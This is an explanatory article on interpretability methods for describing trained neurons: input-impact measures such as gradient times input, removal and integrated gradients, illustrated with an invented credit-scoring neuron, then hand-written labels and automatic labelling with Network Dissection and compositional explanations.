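# Writing definitions of learned neurons from their input impacts, by hand and automatically

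## What is a neuron's impact profile, and what counts as a definition?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. Later layers take in these outputs, until the last layer produces the result, such as a credit score, the name of the object in a photograph, or the next word of a text. Engineers decide how many neurons a network has and how they connect, but training determines what each neuron responds to. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings over many examples until the results are good enough.

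After training, engineers can read every number in the network, but none of the numbers is labeled with what it means. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, try to supply those labels. One way is to compute how strongly each input pushes a neuron up or down, and then write a statement of what the neuron responds to. People write these statements by hand, and programs, including language models, now write them too.

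### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into 0. The result is the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example in which inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 produce an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is above zero, or above a higher threshold they choose.

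The meaning of "neuron" varies a little between fields. In many image networks, the same small set of weights slides across the picture and produces one number per position, and many papers call the whole map of numbers a single neuron. For language models, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count each dimension of any component's output as a neuron. By that count, each layer's output in the base version of BERT, an early language model, has 768 neurons.

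Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the data by error backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error (Montavon, Samek and Müller, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). This procedure doesn't attach words to neurons, and a familiar word may not fit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. It also describes a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

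An invented example shows what the numbers look like. Suppose a bank trains a network to score loan applicants, and one neuron in its first layer computes

activation = max(0, 1.2U + 0.9M − 0.8T − 0.1I − 0.5)

where U is the share of the credit limit that the applicant uses, M is missed payments, T is the length of the credit history and I is income. All four are on a standardised scale on which 0 is the average, so a T of −0.5 means a somewhat shorter history than average. Nobody at the bank asked for this neuron. Training simply arrived at these weights.

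### Three ways to compute input impacts

For a neuron that takes the inputs directly, as this one does, the impact of an input is its weight times its value. Applicant A has U = 1.5, M = 1, T = −0.5 and I = 0.2. The neuron's impact profile for applicant A is the list of four impacts, which are 1.8 for credit use, 0.9 for missed payments, 0.4 for credit history and −0.02 for income. They add up to 3.08, and adding the bias of −0.5 gives an activation of 2.58. Heavy credit use accounts for more than half of that sum of impacts. The short credit history raises the activation because a negative weight multiplies a negative value, and income has almost no effect. Papers also call impacts attributions, contributions or relevance scores.

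The recipe breaks down one layer further in. A deeper neuron has weights too, but they multiply the activations of other neurons, so weight times input would give a profile in terms of units that have no names either. To get back to the original inputs, researchers use the gradient, that is, the slope of the neuron's activation with respect to each input:

impact of input i = xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of the input, a is the neuron's activation, and ∂a/∂xᵢ is the rate at which a changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. The computer finds this slope with the chain rule. It follows every path from the input to the neuron, multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path, and adds up the results. Montavon and colleagues interpret the product of xᵢ and ∂a/∂xᵢ to mean that an input has a large impact if it is present in the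 data and the model reacts to it.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which multiplying by the input reverses a ranking. An investor puts $100,000 in a slow fund, which returns $1.05 per dollar over ten years, and $1,000 in a fast fund, which returns $10 per dollar. The fast fund has the higher slope, 10 against 1.05, so the next dollar should go there. But the slow fund contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the fast fund contributed $10,000. Input impacts measure contributions of this kind, the slope multiplied by the input.

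One can also measure an input's impact without calculus by removing the input, which in practice means setting it to some neutral value, often 0, running the network again and subtracting the new activation from the old. This method is easy to understand but slow, since it takes a separate run for every input; Ancona and colleagues mention cases of several hours for a single image. Computing a gradient covers all the inputs in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

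For applicant A, all three calculations give the same result. Setting U to 0 lowers the activation from 2.58 to 0.78, a drop of 1.8, which equals the weight times the input.

Applicant B uses far more of the credit limit (U = 2.5) and has an average record of missed payments (M = 0), a longer history than average (T = 1) and an average income (I = 0). The activation is 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.7. Gradient times input gives U an impact of 3.0, but setting U to 0 lowers the activation by only 1.7.

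Both numbers are correct. Without U the total inside the brackets would be −1.3, and ReLU turns that into 0, so the last 1.3 of the fall doesn't appear in the activation. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it is the slope at U's actual value, where each extra unit of U adds 1.2. Ancona and colleagues give the general relation, in which removal equals the input times the *average* slope as that input rises from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the actual value. For B the slope is 0 until U reaches about 1.08 and 1.2 from there on. The average slope from 0 to 2.5 is therefore 0.68, and 2.5 × 0.68 = 1.7.

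A popular compromise, integrated gradients, averages the slopes while all the inputs move together in a straight line from a reference point to their actual values. Its selling point is that the impacts always add up to the activation minus the activation at the reference point, a property that papers call completeness. Applied to B with a reference point of zero, it produces yet another set of numbers:

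| Input | B's value | Gradient × input | Removal (set to 0) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (credit use) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.32 |
| M (missed payments) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T (credit history) | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.62 |
| I (income) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The activation is 1.7, and only the last column adds up to it. Gradient times input overshoots because it treats the whole network as roughly linear, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes formally.

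The gradient can also err in the other direction. For an applicant with U = 1, M = 0.5, T = 2 and I = 0, the total is −0.45 and the neuron does not fire. The activation is flat there, so gradient times input gives every input an impact of 0. Yet with T at 0 the activation would be 1.15, so the long credit history keeps this neuron off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates the same problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 and so is the impact, although only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

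Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can settle the matter unless the network behaves linearly. They required the impacts of any group of inputs to add up to the change from removing the whole group, and showed that this holds for groups of every size only in the linear case, where the methods all give the same impacts. The intuition is that one number per input can't capture effects that inputs have jointly. A small joint effect appears for applicant A, where removing U and M together lowers the activation by 2.58, while their separate impacts add up to 2.7.

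The choice of impact measure depends on what one wants to know. On a network for handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their estimated impact on the output. The output fell faster at first with the ranking from single-pixel removal, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients did better. Removal seems to suit questions about a single input, while integrated gradients seems to suit questions about many inputs acting together. For a network with only four inputs, one might as well compute every measure.

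### Compared with what?

All of these numbers depend on a point of comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists the usual choices: zero, the mean of the data, a random draw from the training data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image. For the credit neuron, zero is also the mean, so B's impact of 0 for missed payments means that B's missed payments are average, not that missed payments are irrelevant to the neuron (their weight is 0.9). If the comparison were instead an applicant with U = 1, say a typical heavy user of credit, A's credit use would have an impact of 0.6 instead of 1.8.

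The problem is worse in images, where 0 usually stands for black. Gradient times input gives every black pixel an impact of zero, even if its blackness is part of what the network responds to. Using the mean doesn't solve this, because the average of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is a uniform grey picture that resembles no photograph. Removal can also produce inputs of a kind that never occurred in training, such as a very young borrower with a credit history of average length, and the *Open Problems* review warns that networks may behave oddly on them.

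Explanation methods often disagree on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the inputs in the same order. The comparison looked at explanations of whole predictions, not of single hidden neurons, but the mathematics is the same. An impact profile is therefore incomplete unless the method and the reference point are given with it.

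A profile may also average over many cases, which can hide large impacts that have opposite signs. Credit history raises A's activation by 0.4 and lowers B's by 0.8. Its average impact is −0.2, which makes it look like a minor input, although the average *size* of its impact is 0.6. When writing a definition from averages, it helps to look at both the average impact and the average size.

### Top-activating examples as a substitute

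Many published descriptions of neurons start from top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which the neuron's activation is highest, rather than from input impacts. *DUNE* (2026), a method for image networks, shows the usual procedure, which is to run a large dataset such as ImageNet through the network, record the neuron's activation at every location in every image, and keep the k highest. The procedure for text is similar. *Circuit Insights* (2025) discusses two sets of descriptions built this way. One is on the public website Neuronpedia. The other comes from MaxAct\*, a method that stores the 1,000 highest activations of each unit and shows the describer 15 of them, drawn at random.

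Top-activating examples are easy to collect, and they are real inputs that anyone can look at. They show that the neuron fires strongly on these inputs, but not which part of the input is responsible. If low income tended to go with heavy credit use in the bank's data, the twenty applicants with the highest activations would be mostly poor, and a reader of their files might well conclude that the neuron tracks poverty. The impact profile rules this out, because a unit of income moves the total by 0.1 and a unit of credit use moves it by 1.2. The *Open Problems* review notes that such examples give a correlational account of what activates a neuron, and that a causal account needs other tools, input impacts among them (with the reservations above).

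One of the review's other reasons for caution is that people tend to read their own concepts into a handful of examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the top-activating sentences for certain directions in BERT (fixed weighted mixtures of its neurons). The annotators named very different meanings for the same direction depending on which dataset the sentences came from. Szegedy and colleagues found that people can often give a plausible reading even to arbitrarily chosen directions.

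Looking only at a neuron's top examples also leaves out how it behaves at moderate strength. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an image feature whose strongest examples all contain a tennis ball. At lower activations, the ball is often faint or missing, and the images show green, court-like surfaces with line markings instead. The label "tennis ball" therefore fits the strongest activations but describes the weaker ones poorly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a list of top examples also cannot show whether other inputs matching the description would activate the neuron.

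Input impacts are harder to find for language models, but they exist. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes gradient times input for every preceding token (a word or piece of a word). It reports that beyond the first three layers, the eight tokens just before the one where a neuron fires are increasingly insufficient to explain its firing.

### Label, description, definition

Whichever data the numbers come from, a person still has to interpret them and put the explanation into words. For this reason, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) classes attributions as implicit explanations. Logical rules, stated in terms that someone who knows the subject would understand, are at the explicit end of its scale.

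Statements about neurons fall at various points along that scale, and papers use "explanation", "description" and "label" for nearly all of them. It helps to distinguish three kinds. A *label* is a short name, such as "credit strain" for the bank's neuron. It is useful for reference but makes almost no claim about the neuron. A *loose description* gives the gist, such as "applicants who use a lot of their credit limit and miss payments". A *strict definition* is a claim that the neuron fires on all the inputs its words describe and on no others, so it can turn out to be false.

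The strict version has a formal statement, due to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat the meaning of an explanation E as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for instance, covers "2000", "2001" and so on, along with phrases such as "the year before 2002". The explanation is then correct for a neuron a, relative to a collection of inputs Q, if for every input q in Q

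a(q) > 0 if and only if q belongs to the set that E picks out.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) had already used a similar idea for images, where a good explanation identifies the inputs that activate the neuron.

The loose description of the credit neuron fails this standard in both directions. Applicant B has an unremarkable payment record, so the description excludes B, but the neuron fires at 1.7. The applicant with U = 1, M = 0.5 and T = 2 is above average on both counts, so the description arguably includes this applicant, but the neuron stays at 0. Credit history made the difference in the second case, and the description doesn't mention it.

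A perfect strict definition of this neuron is that it fires exactly when 1.2U + 0.9M − 0.8T − 0.1I is greater than 0.5. But that only repeats the formula, which would not help a loan officer who asked what the neuron responds to. For a neuron deep inside a large network, no reader could understand even the formula. So a useful definition has to give up some accuracy to use words that people know. How much is an open question, but current evidence suggests quite a lot. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked at neurons in sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activations through units that fire only rarely. Of randomly chosen neurons, 79% received a rule in words, but only 26% passed a test on held-out text.

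A strict definition also needs a threshold. Both A and B activate the credit neuron if the threshold is 0, but only A does if it is 2, so the definition would have to change. Some researchers set the threshold at 0 and others at a high percentile of each neuron's own activations. A yes-or-no definition also leaves out differences in degree, such as A's activation being 50% larger than B's.

### Neurons with several meanings, and what happens next

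Some neurons are hard to define because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Feucht and Bau report examples from the early layers of language models, where single neurons activate for several different, individually rare word sequences. In image networks, the top-activating examples of a polysemantic neuron show different concepts, and *DUNE* relies on this to separate them. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by encoding each feature as a pattern across several neurons. This works tolerably well as long as few features are active at once.

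A neuron can have several inputs with large impacts without being polysemantic. The credit neuron combines credit use, missed payments and a short history, but a banker would recognise these as signs of one underlying condition. If a neuron instead fired both for overdrawn customers and for customers from one particular town, an accurate definition would need an "or". Whether two triggers count as related depends partly on the describer's vocabulary, so some cases will be borderline.

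So far, this section has covered what activates a neuron, but not its output effect, which is what the activation does to the network's result. The *Open Problems* review recommends describing both where possible. The credit neuron's own weights don't determine whether a high activation lowers an applicant's score, raises it or makes no difference; that depends on the weights in later layers. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the network uses. Feucht and Bau discuss an image network with a unit whose activations line up with snow. Forcing that unit's activation to zero reduced accuracy on the category "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. Studying the unit's input impacts alone could show that it responds to snow, but not that it affects how well the network recognizes ski resorts.

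## How does a person turn an impact profile into a definition?

To define a neuron by hand, a person has to rank the input impacts, decide which are large enough to mention and how to handle the negative ones, find an idea that covers the rest, choose how general the wording should be, and test the definition on new cases. None of these steps is hard, but each requires judgement, and a different reasonable judgement often leads to a different definition. The bank's credit neuron has only four inputs, so we can show every step.

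### Working through the credit neuron

The ranking depends on whose profile the analyst reads. Applicant A's largest impact comes from credit use. A new applicant, C, uses about as much credit as most people (U = 0.2), has missed many payments (M = 1.5), has a short history (T = −1.5) and earns an average income (I = 0). The neuron fires at 2.29 for C, almost as strongly as for A, but nearly all of that comes from the missed payments and short history. The analyst could also average the size of each impact over all the bank's applicants. If each input follows a normal distribution, this average is about 0.8 times the size of the weight.

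Next comes the cut-off. Suppose the analyst keeps the largest impacts until they make up 80% of the total size of all the impacts.

| Profile | U | M | T | I | Inputs kept | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.02 | U, M | Credit strain |
| Applicant C | 0.24 | 1.35 | 1.2 | 0 | M, T | New borrower who misses payments |
| Average size | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 | U, M, T | Heavy credit use, missed payments and a short history |

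The same rule produces three definitions of the same neuron, and the first two describe rather different people. The 80% cutoff is also arbitrary. At 50%, A's profile would keep only credit use, and at 90% it would also include the short history.

*First-to-Saturate Principle for Consistent Explanations of Neural Networks* (Nalborski, 2024) describes a less arbitrary rule from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. It applies to neurons that use the tanh function, which squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1. The rule adds up the weight-times-input terms from the largest down and stops once the activation passes 0.95, because more inputs can hardly raise it further. In one example, three inputs bring the activation to 0.956 and three more raise it only to 0.964, so the explanation includes only the first three.

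In another example, two inputs are enough, and the rule leaves out a third with an impact of −0.8. This omission is riskier because an activation of 0.95 requires a total of about 1.83. If the two inputs contribute 1.9, including the third would lower the activation from 0.96 to 0.80. FICO keeps the explanation and the network consistent by also removing the third input from the network's calculation, but someone who has to describe a network as it stands can't do that.

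The credit neuron raises the same problem with credit history, which has a negative weight. The analyst could leave it out, but then the definition would wrongly include the applicant from the previous section whose long history kept the neuron off. Adding "unless the credit history is long" would exclude that applicant, but it would also wrongly exclude applicant B, who has a fairly long history and for whom the neuron still fires. The analyst could instead list "a short history" among the causes, but a reader might then think that the neuron needs a short history to fire. A long history actually counts against the other two inputs and can be outweighed by them, which is hard to say in a short phrase.

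The analyst then looks for one idea that covers the remaining inputs. Credit use and missed payments suggest financial strain, while missed payments and a short history suggest inexperience. Nothing in the impact profile supports summarizing all three as "likely to default", as a banker might, because that is a prediction about the applicant. Readers could also easily mistake it for a statement about the neuron's output effect.

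The wording can also be too general or too specific. "Financial difficulty" is too general a paraphrase of "credit strain" because it includes people whose only problem is a very low income. The neuron stays off for such a person, since I = −2 with everything else average gives a total of −0.3. "Maxed-out card and a missed payment" is too specific because it fits A closely but leaves out C.

Finally, the analyst tests the candidate definitions on applicants who weren't used to write them. This requires giving each definition an exact meaning. "Credit strain" means that U and M are both above average, and "new borrower who misses payments" means that M is above average and T is below. A third candidate, "at least two warning signs", requires at least two of high U, high M and low T. Income is average for all four test applicants.

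| Applicant | U | M | T | Activation | Credit strain | New borrower who misses payments | Two warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | yes | no | yes |
| E | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.40 | no | yes | yes |
| F | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | no | no | no |
| G | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | no | no | no |

If any activation above 0 counts as firing, "two warning signs" is correct for three applicants and the other two definitions are correct for two each. If only activations above 0.5 count, "credit strain" is correct for all four. The threshold therefore determines which definition is most accurate, so the analyst should set it before looking at the results. Four cases are far too few for a real test.

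### Neurons small enough to read

Many of these choices would disappear if the neuron had fewer inputs, and FICO builds networks with this in mind. Lenders in the United States and Europe must give rejected applicants reasons, which they already derive from impacts. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) describes doing this for an ordinary regression model by multiplying a difference in each input by its coefficient and ranking the results. With a neural network, someone must first put the hidden neurons into words.

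Nalborski (2025), in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, explains why FICO prefers a maximum of two inputs per hidden neuron. The method sorts each input's impact into one of three states: pushing the neuron down, roughly neutral, or pushing it up. Two inputs give 3² = 9 combinations, and a person can write a reason for each. Six inputs would give 729, which Nalborski considers unmanageable. (The credit neuron, with four, would need 81.) For a neuron that takes the number of debts of $500 or more in collection and the age of the applicant's credit, the nine reasons work like this:

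| | Old credit | Typical credit age | New credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few collections | Names both | Few collections | The stronger one, "offset by" the other |
| Typical number | Old credit | Both typical | New credit |
| Many collections | The stronger one, "offset by" the other | Many collections | Names both |

The "offset by" wording handles negative impacts better than any of the options for the credit neuron because it names both inputs and shows which one outweighed the other. It works because there are only two inputs. The analyst still has to decide where "typical" ends, and the reader of the reason doesn't learn where that is.

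An applicant receives at most three or four reasons, so the system ranks the hidden neurons by the absolute size of their contribution to the score and looks up the reasons for the top few. In Nalborski's example, the contributions are 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1, so the reasons come from the fifth, second and first neurons. The ranking ignores signs, and here the top reason pushed the score in the opposite direction from the other two. Training also favours a few dominant neurons, so that three or four reasons leave out less.

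FICO's *Deep Dive* explains how to limit each neuron to two inputs. Training includes a penalty on the total size of the weights, which shrinks many of them to zero. If a neuron still has too many inputs, engineers train a small new network to reproduce its activation from the same inputs, again with the penalty, and repeat this until every neuron is within the limit. A neuron with many inputs becomes several layers of neurons with two inputs each. Each neuron is simple, but the inputs in later layers are themselves neurons, so a reader may have to follow a chain of definitions to reach the data in the applicant's file.

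Short definitions also help staff remove bias from a network. FICO's *Fighting Bias* describes how staff can compare a neuron's activations across groups of people. If the neuron treats the groups differently, they can use its definition to identify the two inputs that feed it, then retrain the network with that pair forbidden. They need the comparison to find the problem, because a definition that names two innocent-looking inputs would not reveal that together they stand in for race or gender.

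All of this comes from the developer, FICO. FICO says that analysts, business managers and regulators can easily understand the resulting networks, but it doesn't report testing this with any of them.

### When the inputs have no names

Pixels don't have names like the inputs in the bank's table, so an impact profile for an image neuron requires more interpretation. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that recognises a bird called the northern flicker. The map of pixel impacts highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the bird's head, but doesn't show whether their colour or their shape mattered. They warn that leaving this to the viewer can lead to false conclusions.

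They address this by computing a separate map for each channel (the image counterpart of a neuron) and showing it next to other images in which that channel mattered most for the prediction. One channel's images had red spots and another's had black eyes, so the researchers named the channels after those features. They acknowledge that these names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the images. "Black eyes" could equally have been "small dark circles", and telling which name is right would require images of small dark circles that aren't eyes.

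The largest collection of human descriptions of image neurons discussed here shows how much such descriptions vary. Researchers collected it for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) to train MILAN, a program that describes neurons. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks and had three people describe each one, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. The annotators, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, saw the 15 images that activated the neuron most, with the responsible regions highlighted. The researchers asked them to summarise in one sentence everything inside those regions, and told them that the regions "might all show the same thing, or they might show several different things". Annotators first had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for two neurons. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08.

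The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two sentences and gives identical sentences a score of 1. The averages for the seven networks ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. These low scores reflect differences in both wording and meaning. For one neuron, the annotators wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", which all say nearly the same thing. For another, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", which lead to different predictions about a picture of a green garden hose. The three annotators had looked at the same 15 images but chosen different levels of generality, as the analyst does when deciding between "credit strain" and "financial difficulty".

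### Patterns in text

In an influential early study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined neurons in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 out of 65,536. They computed each neuron's activation on every sentence opening in the training data (the openings of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and collected the 25 that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, described each pattern, and classified it as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

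The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, semantic patterns such as TV shows were more common. In a second experiment, which didn't rely on human readers, Geva and colleagues removed the first, the last or a random token from the texts that most activated each of 1,600 neurons, and measured how the activation changed. Removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if those neurons respond more to topics than to particular final words.

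The researchers set the minimum at three texts because they thought a pattern was unlikely to recur that often by chance. This is surely right for a repeated final word, but less clear for topics. Suppose the texts fall evenly into 20 broad topics. Any given topic then has about a 13% chance of appearing at least three times among 25 random texts, so a student would find two or three "patterns" in unrelated texts. Those patterns would cover only about a third of the texts, however, far less than the 65 to 80% in the study. So chance probably accounts for some of the patterns but not for the overall result. The researchers could have checked this more directly by giving the students some random sets of 25 texts without telling them. And since only one student read each neuron's texts, we can't tell whether a second would have found the same patterns.

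With 3.6 patterns per neuron, a single phrase would often not be enough. The students could write several phrases and leave the remaining texts unexplained.

### Naming and grouping by hand at Anthropic

More recently, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic named units by hand to trace how a model reaches a particular answer. Because many of the model's own neurons are polysemantic, they trained a substitute for part of the model, made of units called features, which fire rarely and are often easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a network diagram in which each arrow shows the impact of one feature on another. They calculated this impact in a similar way to the credit neuron's, by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight that connects it to the second.

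Even after pruning, such a graph often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers have to name and group the features to make it readable. The evidence they use to name a feature depends on its layer. In the early layers, many features fire on a specific word or a few related ones, and the texts that activate them are enough. In the late layers, many features promote specific next words, so the researchers name them after that effect, for example "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researchers combine example texts, the words the feature promotes or suppresses, and its connections to other features. Automatic labels sometimes served as a starting point, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable.

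How researchers group features depends on the question they are asking. In one prompt, the model completes the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, with "DAG". Three features fire on the word "Digital", each in response to different spellings and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter matters for this answer. In a prompt about digital cameras, the first letter would not matter, but the differences between the features might. Another group, for the basketball player Michael Jordan, includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. The group's name is reasonable for that prompt, but it would be a wrong definition of the feature.

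They also tried to group features automatically, by clustering them on their connections or on the directions in which the features write to the model, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Arora and colleagues, who have since automated the process, describe the earlier work as ad hoc and object that labels based on example texts and promoted words can miss influences from further away in the text.

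Names given by hand do imply testable predictions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They suppressed a group of features they had named "Texas" and activated a group named "California", which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They fixed the names and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results. But the experiment tests the whole group on one kind of prompt, so it would probably have given the same result even if one of the "Texas" features also responded to something unrelated.

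Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications" and describe the short feature labels as very rough. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A person can define a feature much more confidently when they can check every relevant input, though hardly any subject has few enough inputs for this. Two-digit addition does. When studying the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation on every two-digit addition problem. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a certain sum, and a regular grid means it responds to certain final digits. The plot completely describes the feature within two-digit addition, so the person naming it only has to describe the shape.

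### For and against human judgement

The best argument for writing definitions by hand is that people know things about the subject that aren't in the numbers. The banker used such knowledge to see one condition behind the credit neuron's separate inputs. People can also notice when no single definition fits. Annotators described one of the image neurons as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". At least two of them evidently saw no common idea and listed what was there, which is more useful to a reader than an invented concept such as "outdoor patterns". But if the form had asked for the one concept that the images share, the annotators would likely have supplied one.

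The same knowledge can mislead, since people easily find meaning even in arbitrary directions, as Szegedy's experiments mentioned in the previous section showed. A loan officer who expects the network to detect reckless borrowers will tend to see recklessness in high credit use, though a medical emergency also raises credit use. It helps to ask several people, as the MILAN researchers did, and to settle on the definition before seeing the test results, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Neither precaution is a complete safeguard, because several people may share the same preconception.

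Writing definitions by hand is also slow. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a proposal for automating the grouping step, describes manual grouping as time-intensive, even though that step covers only the features that matter for one prompt. The substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Describing each one once, at the MILAN annotators' pace of 30 seconds per description, would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

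## How does a program pick a definition from a fixed list of concepts?

Once people have labelled a dataset, a program can compare every neuron with the labels, which saves most of the manual work. Bau and colleagues introduced this approach for image networks in 2017 as Network Dissection. Annotators outline and name the things in a collection of photographs, marking which pixels show water, a bed or the colour blue. The program runs the photographs through the network, records where each neuron is active, and names the neuron after the concept whose outlines best match those places. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, which builds on this method, uses a list of 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

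The program doesn't use input impacts. It compares where a neuron is active with where a concept appears, so its definitions are correlational, like those from top-activating examples. But the outlines help to narrow down which part of an image matters. If all the top images show a plane in the sky, the program can check whether the activity lies on the plane or on the sky around it. (Activity on the plane still doesn't prove that the sky plays no part.)

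### Scoring the overlap

The usual measure of a match is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = regions where the neuron is active and the concept is present / regions where at least one of these is true

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 regions, annotators marked water on 150, and 60 regions are in both groups. The union is 100 + 150 − 60 = 190, so the IoU is 60/190, or about 0.32. A perfect match would score 1 and no overlap would score 0.

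Water that doesn't activate the neuron lowers the score, and so does activity where there is no water. IoU is therefore a graded version of the strict definition. But a single number doesn't show which error is larger. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) recommends also reporting how much of the neuron's activity the concept covers and how much of the concept activates the neuron. The table gives both measures for the invented neuron and for two longer definitions.

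| Definition | Regions it covers | Shared with the neuron | IoU | Activity covered | Concept that activates the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 150 | 60 | 0.32 | 60% | 40% |
| Water OR river | 180 | 85 | 0.44 | 85% | 47% |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 150 | 82 | 0.49 | 82% | 55% |

The method also needs a threshold for when a neuron counts as active. Network Dissection uses the highest 0.5% of each neuron's activations, which limits the possible scores. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a neuron that is active only inside it can score at most 0.5/5 = 0.1.

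The threshold can also change which definition the program picks, as it did for the bank's four test applicants. La Rosa and colleagues saw a similar effect in real image networks, where lowering the threshold favoured some categories of label over others.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single concept often fits a neuron badly, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* lets the program join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The program found the last formula in the table for a real neuron (the numbers are invented). Trying every formula would take far too long, so the program uses beam search. It scores all the single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

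In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. The neuron apparently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was only the closest match on the list.

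Part of the average gain may be an artefact, though. A program that can use longer formulas has more chances to match coincidences in the dataset, and its formulas are scored on the same images it searched. The longer formula for the bullring neuron is convincing because its concepts obviously belong together, not because its score is higher.

Human readers had to decide whether the concepts in a formula belonged together. The researchers read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% described something meaningful and 31% mixed unrelated things. For 28 of the 88 meaningful neurons, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One such formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the researchers concluded from the images that the neuron detects vertical rails. No annotator had labelled vertical rails, so the program could only list things that have them.

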